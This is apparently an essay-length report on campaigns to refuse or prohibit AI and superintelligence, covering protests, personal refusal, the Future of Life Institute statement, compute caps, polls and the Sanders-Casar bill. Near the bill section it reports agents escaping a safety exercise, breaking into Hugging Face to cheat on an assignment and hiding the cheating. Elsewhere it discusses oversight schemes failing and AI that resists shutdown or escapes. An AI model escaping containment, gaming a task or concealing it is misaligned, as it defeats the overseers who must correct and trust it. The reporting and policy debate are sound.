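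Some activists are still willing to take personal risks. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Reichstadter had fasted there for 30 days in 2025 without a response from the company's chief executive.

Kaufmyn and her colleagues have begun protesting outside San Francisco's City Hall and hope to win over the city's supervisors. About 20 people came to each of two press conferences about her case. Lawmakers are a more sensible target than a locked office because only governments could impose the ban the group wants. But a city can't stop companies from training models elsewhere, so even if San Francisco did everything the group asked, most of the work would be left to Congress and other countries.

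## People who refuse AI altogether

Stop AI would ban AI-generated books and pictures, partly to protect artists. Many people who don't share the group's fear of extinction also want to protect artists, and they usually start by refusing to use AI themselves.

In early 2026 the novelist Paul Kingsnorth, in his manifesto *Writers Against AI*, asked other writers to pledge not to use AI in their writing, not to support writers who do, and to support writers, illustrators and editors whose work is entirely human-made. The manifesto doesn't call for any law, and there is no organisation to join. Anyone who agrees can print a free logo in their books. Kingsnorth's page of logos, *AGAINST AI*, has a second set for readers who accept the same pledges, which for them mainly means choosing whose books to buy.

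Jason Polak wants AI stopped by force. In *The FAQ of Artificial Intelligence*, he vows not to use generative AI and says he would bankrupt every AI company and prevent all AI researchers from doing further research. He would eliminate even machine learning as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, because he thinks it leads to programs like ChatGPT. This is stricter than Stop AI's lowest limit, which would allow a beginner's digit recogniser. Polak doesn't explain how a law could distinguish the simplest AI he would ban from ordinary statistics.

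In *I do not support AI safety*, Polak also refuses to sign petitions for safer AI. He thinks safety rules help AI become established in society, and he would rather it stayed unpleasant so that people rejected it. This risks other people's welfare, since they may keep using a harmful product that is also useful. The risk is greater if the extinction argument is right, because nobody could reject a superintelligence after it had taken control.

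Britt Paris, who studies the politics of internet infrastructure, is more moderate. In *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, Paris (2026) argues that companies call AI inevitable to sell it, as promoters of railways and dot-com shares did, and that it won't be everywhere if enough people decline to use it. She does not define the right to refuse in legal terms, and she would welcome small-scale technology controlled by workers' cooperatives. The AI Resist List, a catalogue of actions against AI companies, likewise targets large generative systems rather than everything called AI.

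Schools' refusals have mostly been partial and temporary. In September 2026, New York City's public schools banned students up to eighth grade from using generative AI for a year (Associated Press, *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students*, 2026). Teachers there may still plan lessons with AI, and there are exceptions for assistive technology used by disabled students and English learners (Gould, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026). Los Angeles blocked generative AI on student devices in all grades while officials wrote a policy. One seventh-grade teacher sees a place for AI in education, but not in her own classroom (Shuller, *AI Has a Place in Education, Just Not in My Classroom*).

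In the arts, the president of DC Comics promised that the company would not support AI-generated stories or artwork while he and a colleague were in charge. In June 2025, more than 70 authors asked publishers to promise never to release books made by machines (Michigan Public, 2025). Some of the artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) have removed their art from searchable platforms.

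Not everyone who avoids AI does so on principle. Of 373 Italian non-users in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), about 60% preferred not to use chatbots or saw no point in them, while the rest had never heard of them or didn't know how to use them. Among students at an American university who answered open-ended questions, about 13% declined AI for ethical reasons, according to Hossain's *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026).

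### Work

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has some of the best evidence that people are losing jobs to AI. In American payroll records, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and grew about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

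The economists do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that blaming AI was a mistake, in reply to an earlier version of the study that put the gap at 16%.

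Freelancing offers more direct evidence. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites a study of one large platform where posts for writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. A good reputation may not help much, since research cited in *From Producing to Validating* (2026) found that top-rated freelancers fared no better than others.

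Hasan also interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Twenty-one used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. One remembered an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, and said people now charge one to three. Another said clients offered her less because they could do the job with AI too. In what Hasan calls the "adoption bind", each worker adopts AI to keep up, while competitors and clients with the same tools push prices down. Someone who refuses alone still faces the lower prices and works more slowly. The argument about work is therefore a much stronger case for rules covering a whole trade than for individual refusal.

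The usual reply is at least two centuries old. A Manchester handbill from 1812, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, told weavers that machines made cloth cheaper, so people bought more of it and four times as many spinners and weavers had work. It also listed as a benefit that small children could now earn their keep. The argument about the total number of jobs is serious, but it is little comfort to someone whose own skill no longer pays.

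### Authorship

Writers object that companies trained models on their books without permission. Kingsnorth says that Anthropic pirated four of his. In September 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of writers and publishers. Many authors also fear for their income, and half of British novelists think AI is likely to replace their work entirely (University of Cambridge, *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*).

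Licences and payment could resolve the complaint about permission, but they wouldn't satisfy Kingsnorth. He says he doesn't much care about jobs, even his own. He expects AI to write serious novels soon, perhaps better ones than people write, but he still doesn't want them because he thinks telling stories is part of being human.

There is some evidence that readers could lose variety even if each machine-written text were good. Hossain describes three studies of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which human writing added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as GPT-4's did. GPT-4 is an old model, so the difference may be smaller now.

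The scientists Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu reply in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* that AI lets people create things they otherwise lack the skill or time to make. This is a good reason not to forbid the tools, but it doesn't give Kingsnorth a reason to use them or to read what they produce.

### Learning

The argument from learning is the best supported of the five, at least for students. In one randomised experiment that Hossain reviews, students who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but didn't become correspondingly better at applying what they had learned to other tasks. In another study, people who wrote with AI had trouble recalling essays they had just finished, and their brains showed less connectivity. *10 reasons to resist AI*, an article in the activist magazine Waging Nonviolence, goes too far when it claims that AI is "literally shrinking people's brains",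 because less connectivity during a writing task doesn't mean that the brain has shrunk.

The best reply is that the effect depends on how people use AI. For example, a student can ask a chatbot to criticise a draft rather than to write it. Walker (2026) notes in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that some studies found personalised AI tutors improved learning. She also quotes a former head of Chicago's schools, who warned against giving up tools that help students who have special needs or are learning English.

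Boutin-Cooper and Puglisi (2026), in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, contend that generative AI isn't really benefiting anyone, disabled or not. It is hard to believe that no disabled user benefits. Their complaint that companies make the decisions with little input from disabled people is more convincing.

The evidence on learning supports New York's limits on children better than it supports refusal by adults. An accountant who asks AI to draft a letter, for example, usually isn't trying to get better at writing letters.

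### Energy and wealth

Waging Nonviolence cites an estimate that data centres will use nearly 1,050 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, which would rank them fifth among countries. The figure includes ordinary web and business computing, so AI's share is smaller. The magazine also reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates asthma, rose 9% in Boxtown, a Black neighbourhood of Memphis, after xAI built a gas-powered data centre.

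Much of this damage comes from how companies generate the electricity. Clean power would remove most of the air pollution without anyone giving up AI, but the demand for water and land would remain. The energy argument therefore supports rules for data centres at least as strongly as it supports refusal, and one person saves very little by not using AI.

Some people who refuse AI argue that it enriches a few companies while harming other people. Workers in Kenya earned about $2 an hour sorting vile text used to train ChatGPT to avoid it. By Kingsnorth's figures, Anthropic's record settlement was about 0.4% of investors' valuation of the company. Paris adds that if AI shares collapse, ordinary people will lose pensions they didn't know were invested in them.

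Moore and Ogbunu answer that abstinence could increase inequality, since privileged people already use AI for essays, homework and languages. Paris says AI barely works, but the freelancers lost income largely because it works well enough to replace them. She could reply that a client may offer less for a job just because they believe AI can do it, as happened to one of Hasan's interviewees. Still, people who say both that AI is useless and that it will take everyone's job need to explain how both can be true.

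### What the Luddites wanted

Critics often call people who refuse AI Luddites, after the English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811. Binfield writes in *Writings of the Luddites* that attempts to block powered machinery by law had already failed. The workers signed their letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who supposedly broke his knitting frame with a hammer but probably never existed.

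Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddite rebellion and considers himself a Luddite, said in NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that the workers hated the way owners used the machines, not the machines themselves. A Nottingham magistrate's letter of February 1812, in The National Archives, largely supports him. About a fifth of the knitters in many places had been out of work, and some manufacturers took advantage of this by paying less. The magistrate thought resentment of those manufacturers was the main cause of the attacks. The frame-breakers seldom stole anything, and once returned some cloth the next day.

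Some Luddites did want the new machines gone, and Merchant's account fits Yorkshire less well. In March 1812, thirty or more men with blackened faces broke into a Yorkshire cloth-dresser's house, destroyed his shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow up the premises if they found machinery there again. Even near Nottingham, men broke five frames whose workers were earning the full price.

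The government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 it hanged 17 men at York, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The Luddites had themselves threatened to kill informers.

"Luddite" is now both an insult and a name some people adopt with pride. After Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres, The Washington Post wrote that such a ban "would make the Luddites look good". Sanders protested that he was not a Luddite, and Nichols replied in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance* that there was no shame in being one. Students tired of smartphones have formed Luddite clubs, and Kappan's *Teach like a Luddite* (2025) recommends the movement to teachers as a model.

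The comparison with the Luddites fits Kingsnorth less well than it might seem to, because most Luddites worked with machines every day and wanted a say over wages and quality. Hollywood's writers are closer to the Luddites. After a strike in 2023, they won a contract that gave them some control over how studios use AI. Moore and Ogbunu use the same history to argue against abstaining from AI.

### Why a ban on research would satisfy few of them

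If researchers proved that no AI system would ever escape human control or kill anyone, the extinction argument for a ban would disappear, but people who refuse AI for other reasons would have almost as much to object to as before. People who fear extinction would get most of what they want if governments ended all AI research, even if today's chatbots kept running.

| Objection | If AI were perfectly safe | If research stopped but today's chatbots kept running |
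|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Work | Remains | Remains for jobs that present models can do |
| Authorship | Remains | Remains |
| Learning | Remains | Remains |
| Energy | Remains | Mostly remains, since most of the energy goes on use |
| Wealth | Remains | Mostly remains |

If companies withdrew every public chatbot but kept training stronger models in private, schools and novelists would have much less to complain about, while Yudkowsky would be just as worried.

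People who refuse AI seem to do so for reasons other than extinction. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons scientists gave for not using AI tools into themes, and extinction was not among them. The environment came up 25 times and the conduct of AI companies 24 times, followed by mistrust, bad code, professional standards and loss of skill.

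The journalist Ginnia Cheng interviewed Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, for Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Rehman believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and has put her astrophysics degree on hold to try to prevent it, but she sees AI's potential and is not a technophobe. Kingsnorth, by contrast, thinks AI will destroy our grip on reality even if it doesn't kill us.

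Some people hold both kinds of objection. Polak wants to end both the use of AI and research on it, and many members of PauseAI joined because of harms that already exist. But holding one objection doesn't require holding the other.

### Shared policies and mutual distrust

A moratorium on new data centres is probably the easiest policy for the two camps to agree on, because it would limit pollution and electricity demand as well as the chips available for training. Sanders said he wanted to slow AI down and give democracy time to catch up, which either camp could support. The camps would disagree about details such as whether a data centre could be moved to another country, which would help the people living near it but do nothing to prevent extinction.

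They also agree that companies should have to prove their products are safe. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told the Associated Press that AI companies should show that their products teach effectively and don't cause widespread cheating. Supporters of a conditional ban would place a similar burden on anyone who wants to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues want alignment work to continue during a halt, while Polak wants no part in making AI safer. Paris distrusts what she calls "Silicon Valley doomers" and treats their predictions of imminent superintelligence as part of the hype that attracts investors. She writes that even those with a grim view of AGI advise people to acquiesce. This is unfair to Yudkowsky and PauseAI, who want governments to stop AGI. She has more reason to distrust company leaders who warn of catastrophe while building the technology.

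The distrust also has a practical cause. People who fear extinction need the public to believe that AI may soon be extremely powerful, and Paris thinks such claims are sales talk. The camps also disagree about tactics. Waging Nonviolence recommends making AI "profoundly uncool" through ridicule, whereas PauseAI objects to attacks on the character of people in the industry.

### Shaming people who use AI

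Decolonial Futures, a collective that experiments with AI and shares many of the refusers' concerns, offers the most thorough criticism of shaming. Its *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* argues that people who fear public shame often keep using AI but stop talking about it, which makes it harder for others to discuss the risks or see who relies on the tools. The collective also points out that people kept using cars and smartphones long after their harms were well known.

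The collective's other objection is that companies also sell AI to businesses, governments and armies, so it expects development to continue even if the public stopped using AI. This probably overstates the case, because consumer subscriptions also bring in money, and organised boycotts try to reduce that income. Still, embarrassing a student for using AI on an essay doesn't put pressure on military buyers.

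Waging Nonviolence argues that ridicule works, citing the closure of Meta's virtual world and of OpenAI's video business, Sora. But it says the products closed because people weren't using them, which doesn't show that mockery drove users away. OpenAI also went on training other models.

Shaming can also be unfair to people with few alternatives. Of the 30 freelancers Hasan interviewed, 18 supported their families fully or in part. A novelist with an established readership can give up AI much more easily than a beginner bidding for three-dollar logo jobs.

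Decolonial Futures respects people who abstain on principle, as long as they don't try to coerce others. Kingsnorth's first pledge clearly meets that condition, and he promises only that people can resist AI in their own lives. His second pledge is harder to defend, because refusing to support writers who use AI gives them a reason to hide that they use it.

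## The Statement on Superintelligence: a prohibition with conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence statement that people with different objections to AI could sign. The signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. They don't specify who should impose the prohibition or how.

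The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the early signatories the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell, who later testified at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, also signed, but said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading is generous, because the statement explicitly calls for a "prohibition".

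The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted the absence of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Shapira in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from the following month, that the signatories had different reasons. Mullen saw losing control of AI as a threat to national security. Others feared that workers would end up living on handouts from the government or a technology company, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. Proof that people could control the system would address Mullen's concern but not those of the others, who would have to rely on the condition about public support.

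The institute also defined superintelligence in two ways. Its announcement describes a system that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The statement's preamble, as reproduced in the commentator Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, uses the phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks". A model that outperformed everyone at mathematics, law and programming but couldn't learn a new job over several months might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

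### Who could end the prohibition, and when

Nobody has the job of declaring a scientific consensus. Tegmark wants independent experts with no financial stake to make the judgement, as in drug approval. But many of the leading experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them, and many well-known outsiders have already taken a side. Bengio, for example, signed the statement and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, perhaps the nearest thing to an official panel.

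The experts would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Tegmark gives the example of nuclear power, where he says a company must calculate that a reactor will melt down less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building. If regulators accepted the same yearly risk for a superintelligence, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 1%. A 1% chance of a meltdown may be tolerable because nearly everyone would survive it. Scientists could agree that a superintelligence had a 1% chance of causing extinction and still disagree about whether that was safe enough.

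The word "will" makes the condition stricter than "could" would. Scientists might agree that a careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely but doubt that real companies would be that careful. To agree that it will be built safely, they would have to predict how executives and governments would behave, as well as how the machine would.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed Tegmark in the debate. Ball thinks a prohibition would prevent researchers from getting the evidence needed to end it, because they can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one and testing it in a constrained setting. He also thinks it would be dangerous for governments to let only one approved group do this, because that would create a monopoly, perhaps a global one.

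Some evidence is available without building anything. Tegmark and three graduate students analysed recursive scalable oversight, a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. Tegmark says it failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. A calculation like this can give people a reason not to build a system. A favourable result would be less convincing, because it would rest on assumptions about a machine that nobody had seen.

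In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and runs the institute, wants developers to prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI to help extend it to much larger programs. Proof is attractive because it doesn't require running the system, but "safely" is much harder to define mathematically than "has an off switch".

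The statement asks for a prohibition of unknown length. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, goes too far in arguing that it amounts to a permanent ban because nobody can cleanly meet either condition. Public support is measurable and can change within a few years. Scientific consensus would probably take much longer, and Scher and colleagues think their own similar conditions could take decades to meet. Vague conditions could also end a prohibition too early, since a government that wanted to build superintelligence could appoint a friendly panel, commission a poll and announce that it had met both. Much would therefore depend on who wrote the rules for ending the prohibition.

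### What Aguirre would still build

The statement doesn't describe what developers should make instead of superintelligence. The fullest account of what its supporters might allow is Aguirre's essay, which he published seven months earlier as his own opinion.

He suggests reading "AGI" as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can do long tasks or take complex real-world actions with little supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it works in many fields, including some its developers didn't train it for, and can learn new tasks. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine all three, because they could replace people altogether and would be hard to control. He would keep tools with one or two of these properties, though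 those with two would need careful management.

Regulators would use the properties to assign systems to tiers. Three current products would probably fall as follows:

| Product | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | No | No | Yes | Nothing for training, possibly approval for release |
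| A driverless taxi | Yes | No | Yes, if it drives as well as an expert | Registration before training, then outside audits and an approved safety case |
| OpenAI's Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Government approval before training, then a guarantee that the risk is low |

Aguirre himself classes AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, and self-driving vehicles as autonomous but not general. Astra's placement is a judgment based on how companies now sell such models, as agents that do long tasks by themselves. It also fits the remark about AGI that Axios reported from OpenAI's president.

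If that is right, Astra, which is already on sale, falls in the most restricted tier below outright prohibition. OpenAI would need to guarantee limits on the harm Astra could do and build in an off switch that nobody could remove. No company can yet give such a guarantee for a model of this kind. Selling Astra as a chatbot that takes no actions would not exempt OpenAI from these requirements, because a customer could easily connect it to tools and turn it into an agent. The underlying problem, which Aguirre admits in a footnote, is that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

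He proposes that governments forbid outright any model that takes more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train or runs at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, until an international agreement lifts the caps. The training cap is a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, and no existing model had reached it when he wrote in March 2025. Ho and colleagues measured a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. At that rate, a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP training run in December 2026 would achieve what took nearly seven times as much computation in March 2025, so regulators would have had to lower the cap to about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by then to keep the same level of capability out of reach.

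The cap on speed limits how much computation a system can use per second once it is trained, which a limit on training alone would not. It allows one system to use about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. By Aguirre's rough estimates, an ordinary chatbot needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so under the cap it could run at least 10,000 times faster. But o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, used so much computation on a set of abstract puzzles that it would have needed about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the whole cap, to keep up with a person.

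Aguirre would also count the computation behind any larger model that supplied training data, so that developers couldn't get around the training cap by training a small model to copy a forbidden one. For enforcement he relies on security features in the chips. For example, a chip could show where it is by answering signed messages. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be less than about 1,500 kilometres from the sender. He thinks current chips already have the hardware for a first version, whereas Scher and colleagues expect secure chips to take two to five years.

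*Engineering the future*, the chapter on these tools in the web edition of Keep The Future Human, argues that people would lose surprisingly little by waiting. It admits that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this "a real cost". It also predicts that large numbers of people will lose work over several years even without AGI, so the plan wouldn't satisfy people who oppose AI because of jobs.

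### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Ball's main objection to the statement is that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and he expects any workable definition to cover things people want. He imagines a future model that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up several sciences, and outdone every human at coding and legal reasoning, and that also helps with AI research. In 2025 he guessed that such a model would exist by about 2030 without threatening anyone, yet many definitions would include it. Lawmakers might end up banning whichever version of GPT came two releases after the current one.

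Tegmark replied that the law needn't mention superintelligence. Before releasing a system, a company would have to show an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American drug regulator, that the system would not help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. He compared this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Regulators make companies look for every side effect and then weigh the harms against the benefits, without specifically banning drugs that cause missing limbs.

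Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had injured more than 100,000 American babies, but the actual history supports his case better. The drug injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States because the American regulator had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety.

Ball answered that aviation regulators check specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane won't crash. Nobody has a comparable list of facts to check for a general-purpose AI model. He also fears that the regulator's remit would grow. He said he wouldn't support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but the outcome wouldn't worry him. A panel that included unions and other interest groups, however, might block a useful model because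 it threatened jobs.

By this point Tegmark was defending a licensing system, and Ball noticed that he had spent little time on the statement itself. Under drug licensing, a company that proves its product safe and effective can sell it whether or not most people want it to exist, but under the statement, a company with a perfectly safe superintelligence would still have to wait for public support. AI licensing would also need to apply before training, not just before sale, because a dangerous AI might escape or be stolen while still in the laboratory.

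Tegmark said the statement's vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". People agreed that the law should forbid child pornography before settling the age limit or the exact definition, and that agreement gave lawmakers a reason to work out the details. This is a fair defence of a petition, but it doesn't help much with Ball's problem, because people can recognise a child far more easily than the point at which an AI model becomes too capable. Numerical tests may help. Tegmark co-wrote a definition of AGI under which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but a legislature would still have to choose the score at which to stop.

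Ball and Tegmark's disagreement rests on very different estimates of the danger. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if governments impose no safety standards. At Tegmark's figure, a ban would be worth having even if it were clumsily defined, but at Ball's, almost any harm to medicine or science would outweigh its benefits.

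### Warnings that nobody could enforce it

Ball doubts that countries would cooperate on a ban, and thinks the United States would be badly hurt by slowing down alone. He also thinks software is very hard to regulate directly. He would rather guard physical bottlenecks, such as the companies that make DNA to order, which can check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen. This is a sensible defence against misuse in biology, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI system that tries to take control by other means.

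Tegmark expects China to restrain itself because he thinks the Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. As evidence, he repeats a story from Musk, who says he told senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China instead of them. Tegmark adds that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The anecdote is weaker than the general argument about the party's interests, because China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and one conversation is unlikely to have produced new rules so quickly.

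Aguirre concedes that outsiders have a poor record of stopping a major power from developing a technology it badly wants. His plan therefore requires the United States and China each to decide on its own against superintelligence, with inspections to reassure each about the other. Like the critics of long pauses, he expects the caps to become harder to maintain over time.

Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, proposes a smaller first step in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Britain would ban the development of superintelligence within its borders and then recruit other countries to the effort. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the law would affect at least one leading developer. But Google could move the work abroad, and a British ban would probably matter more as an example to other countries than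 as a restraint on developers.

### Polls on a prohibition

The most direct recent test of public support for the prohibition is the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February. It found that 69% agreed and 9% disagreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The margin of error was 4.7 points.

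The institute campaigns for the prohibition, and a question that mentions safety and consensus encourages people to agree. Respondents also supported almost all the other principles. The prohibition had the lowest agreement of the individual principles in the published results, while 83% wanted operators to be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. But even if the wording inflated support a good deal, the 9% who opposed the prohibition are a very small share.

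Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" is much weaker. It seems to come from the institute's 2025 poll, in which 5% supported the existing, unregulated development of AI. The other 95% would include people who were undecided or wanted ordinary safety rules. In the same poll, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

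Later polls from 2026 point the same way, though their questions differed. In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported on a bill that combines a pause with a ban, so the figure doesn't measure support for the ban alone. In late October, just over a year after the statement, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

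Other results show why people might support a prohibition even if extinction is not their main fear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but a computer scientist at the university said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. CBS News found that Americans were optimistic about AI's contribution to science but concerned about jobs. It also found that they want to slow development rather than stop it. This is compatible with the February result, because someone can want today's AI to develop slowly and superintelligence never to arrive.

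On these figures, the statement's condition of strong public support is far from met in the United States. The signatories didn't say which public they meant, and a superintelligence built in California would affect people in every country.

### From one sentence to a wider campaign

In March 2026 a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The coalition wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), its 33 principles range from labels on AI-generated content to criminal penalties for some executives. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed, including PauseAI and unions of teachers and actors. The wider range of principles gives people who care mainly about work or children a reason to join those who fear extinction.

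One principle repeats the prohibition on superintelligence but requires scientists to agree that developers "can" build it safely, where the 2025 statement uses "will". The "can" condition is easier to meet, because a safe method would be enough even if some companies might not use it. Suleyman, who was not on the 2025 list, signed this version, though there is no evidence that he did so because of the wording.

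Another principle, stricter than anything in the statement, bars developers from designing AI systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve themselves autonomously, and sets no conditions for lifting the ban. AI companies increasingly use their models for AI research, so a strict reading of "autonomously self-improve" could restrict work they are already doing.

The institute also began an advertising campaign in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million. This complicates the condition about public support, because the group that wants governments to wait for the public's consent is also paying to influence it. Such advertising is an ordinary part of politics, and the AI companies can do it too.

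Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and signed the statement, has pressed for binding law. In June he argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. In September he urged governments to act rather than wait for "another warning shot" in a TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). Sanders had announced his bill twenty days earlier. It would ban superintelligence permanently, while the statement calls for a conditional ban.

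## The American proposals of 2026: a ban, a slowdown and a lawsuit

On 25 March 2026, before he tried to ban superintelligence, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres, to last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (Sanders, 2026). The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reports that the moratorium would cover upgrades as well as new buildings, including sites that use more than 20 megawatts.

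A 20-megawatt site could run about 14,000 H100 chips with their cooling. At half their top speed, those chips would take about seventeen days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took to train. So the sites Sanders wanted to stop are large enough to train a model on that scale. The moratorium would have limited growth in computing power, but companies could still have trained more capable models in their existing data centres, many of which are far larger.

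### What the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Their announcement cited the July attack on Hugging Face, in which, according to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise. The agents broke into the company to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. Sanders said it is irresponsible to let AI leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control.

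The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

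People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution, loss of their charter and a permanent end to their business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already made.

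Nobody knows how long the pause would last. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president who disliked the new AI department might prolong the pause by leaving posts empty to weaken it, while one who wanted to end the pause quickly could fill the posts and issue lenient rules.

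Developers could keep improving smaller models during a pause. If training efficiency tripled each year, the rate Ho and colleagues measured, then after two years a legal run just under the limit would achieve what now takes 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The lower and higher estimates discussed earlier, 2.1-fold and tenfold a year, give about 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>. A short pause would therefore hold back the largest models fairly well, but a long one would need a limit that falls over time.

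### What would happen to research

The bill would affect research much less than Scher and colleagues' treaty would. Sanders and Casar's summary includes no ban on publishing, teaching or funding work on better training methods. A developer could repeat all the experiments behind the transformer 250,000 times without reaching the limit for advanced AI. Most university research would continue, as would narrow AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs.

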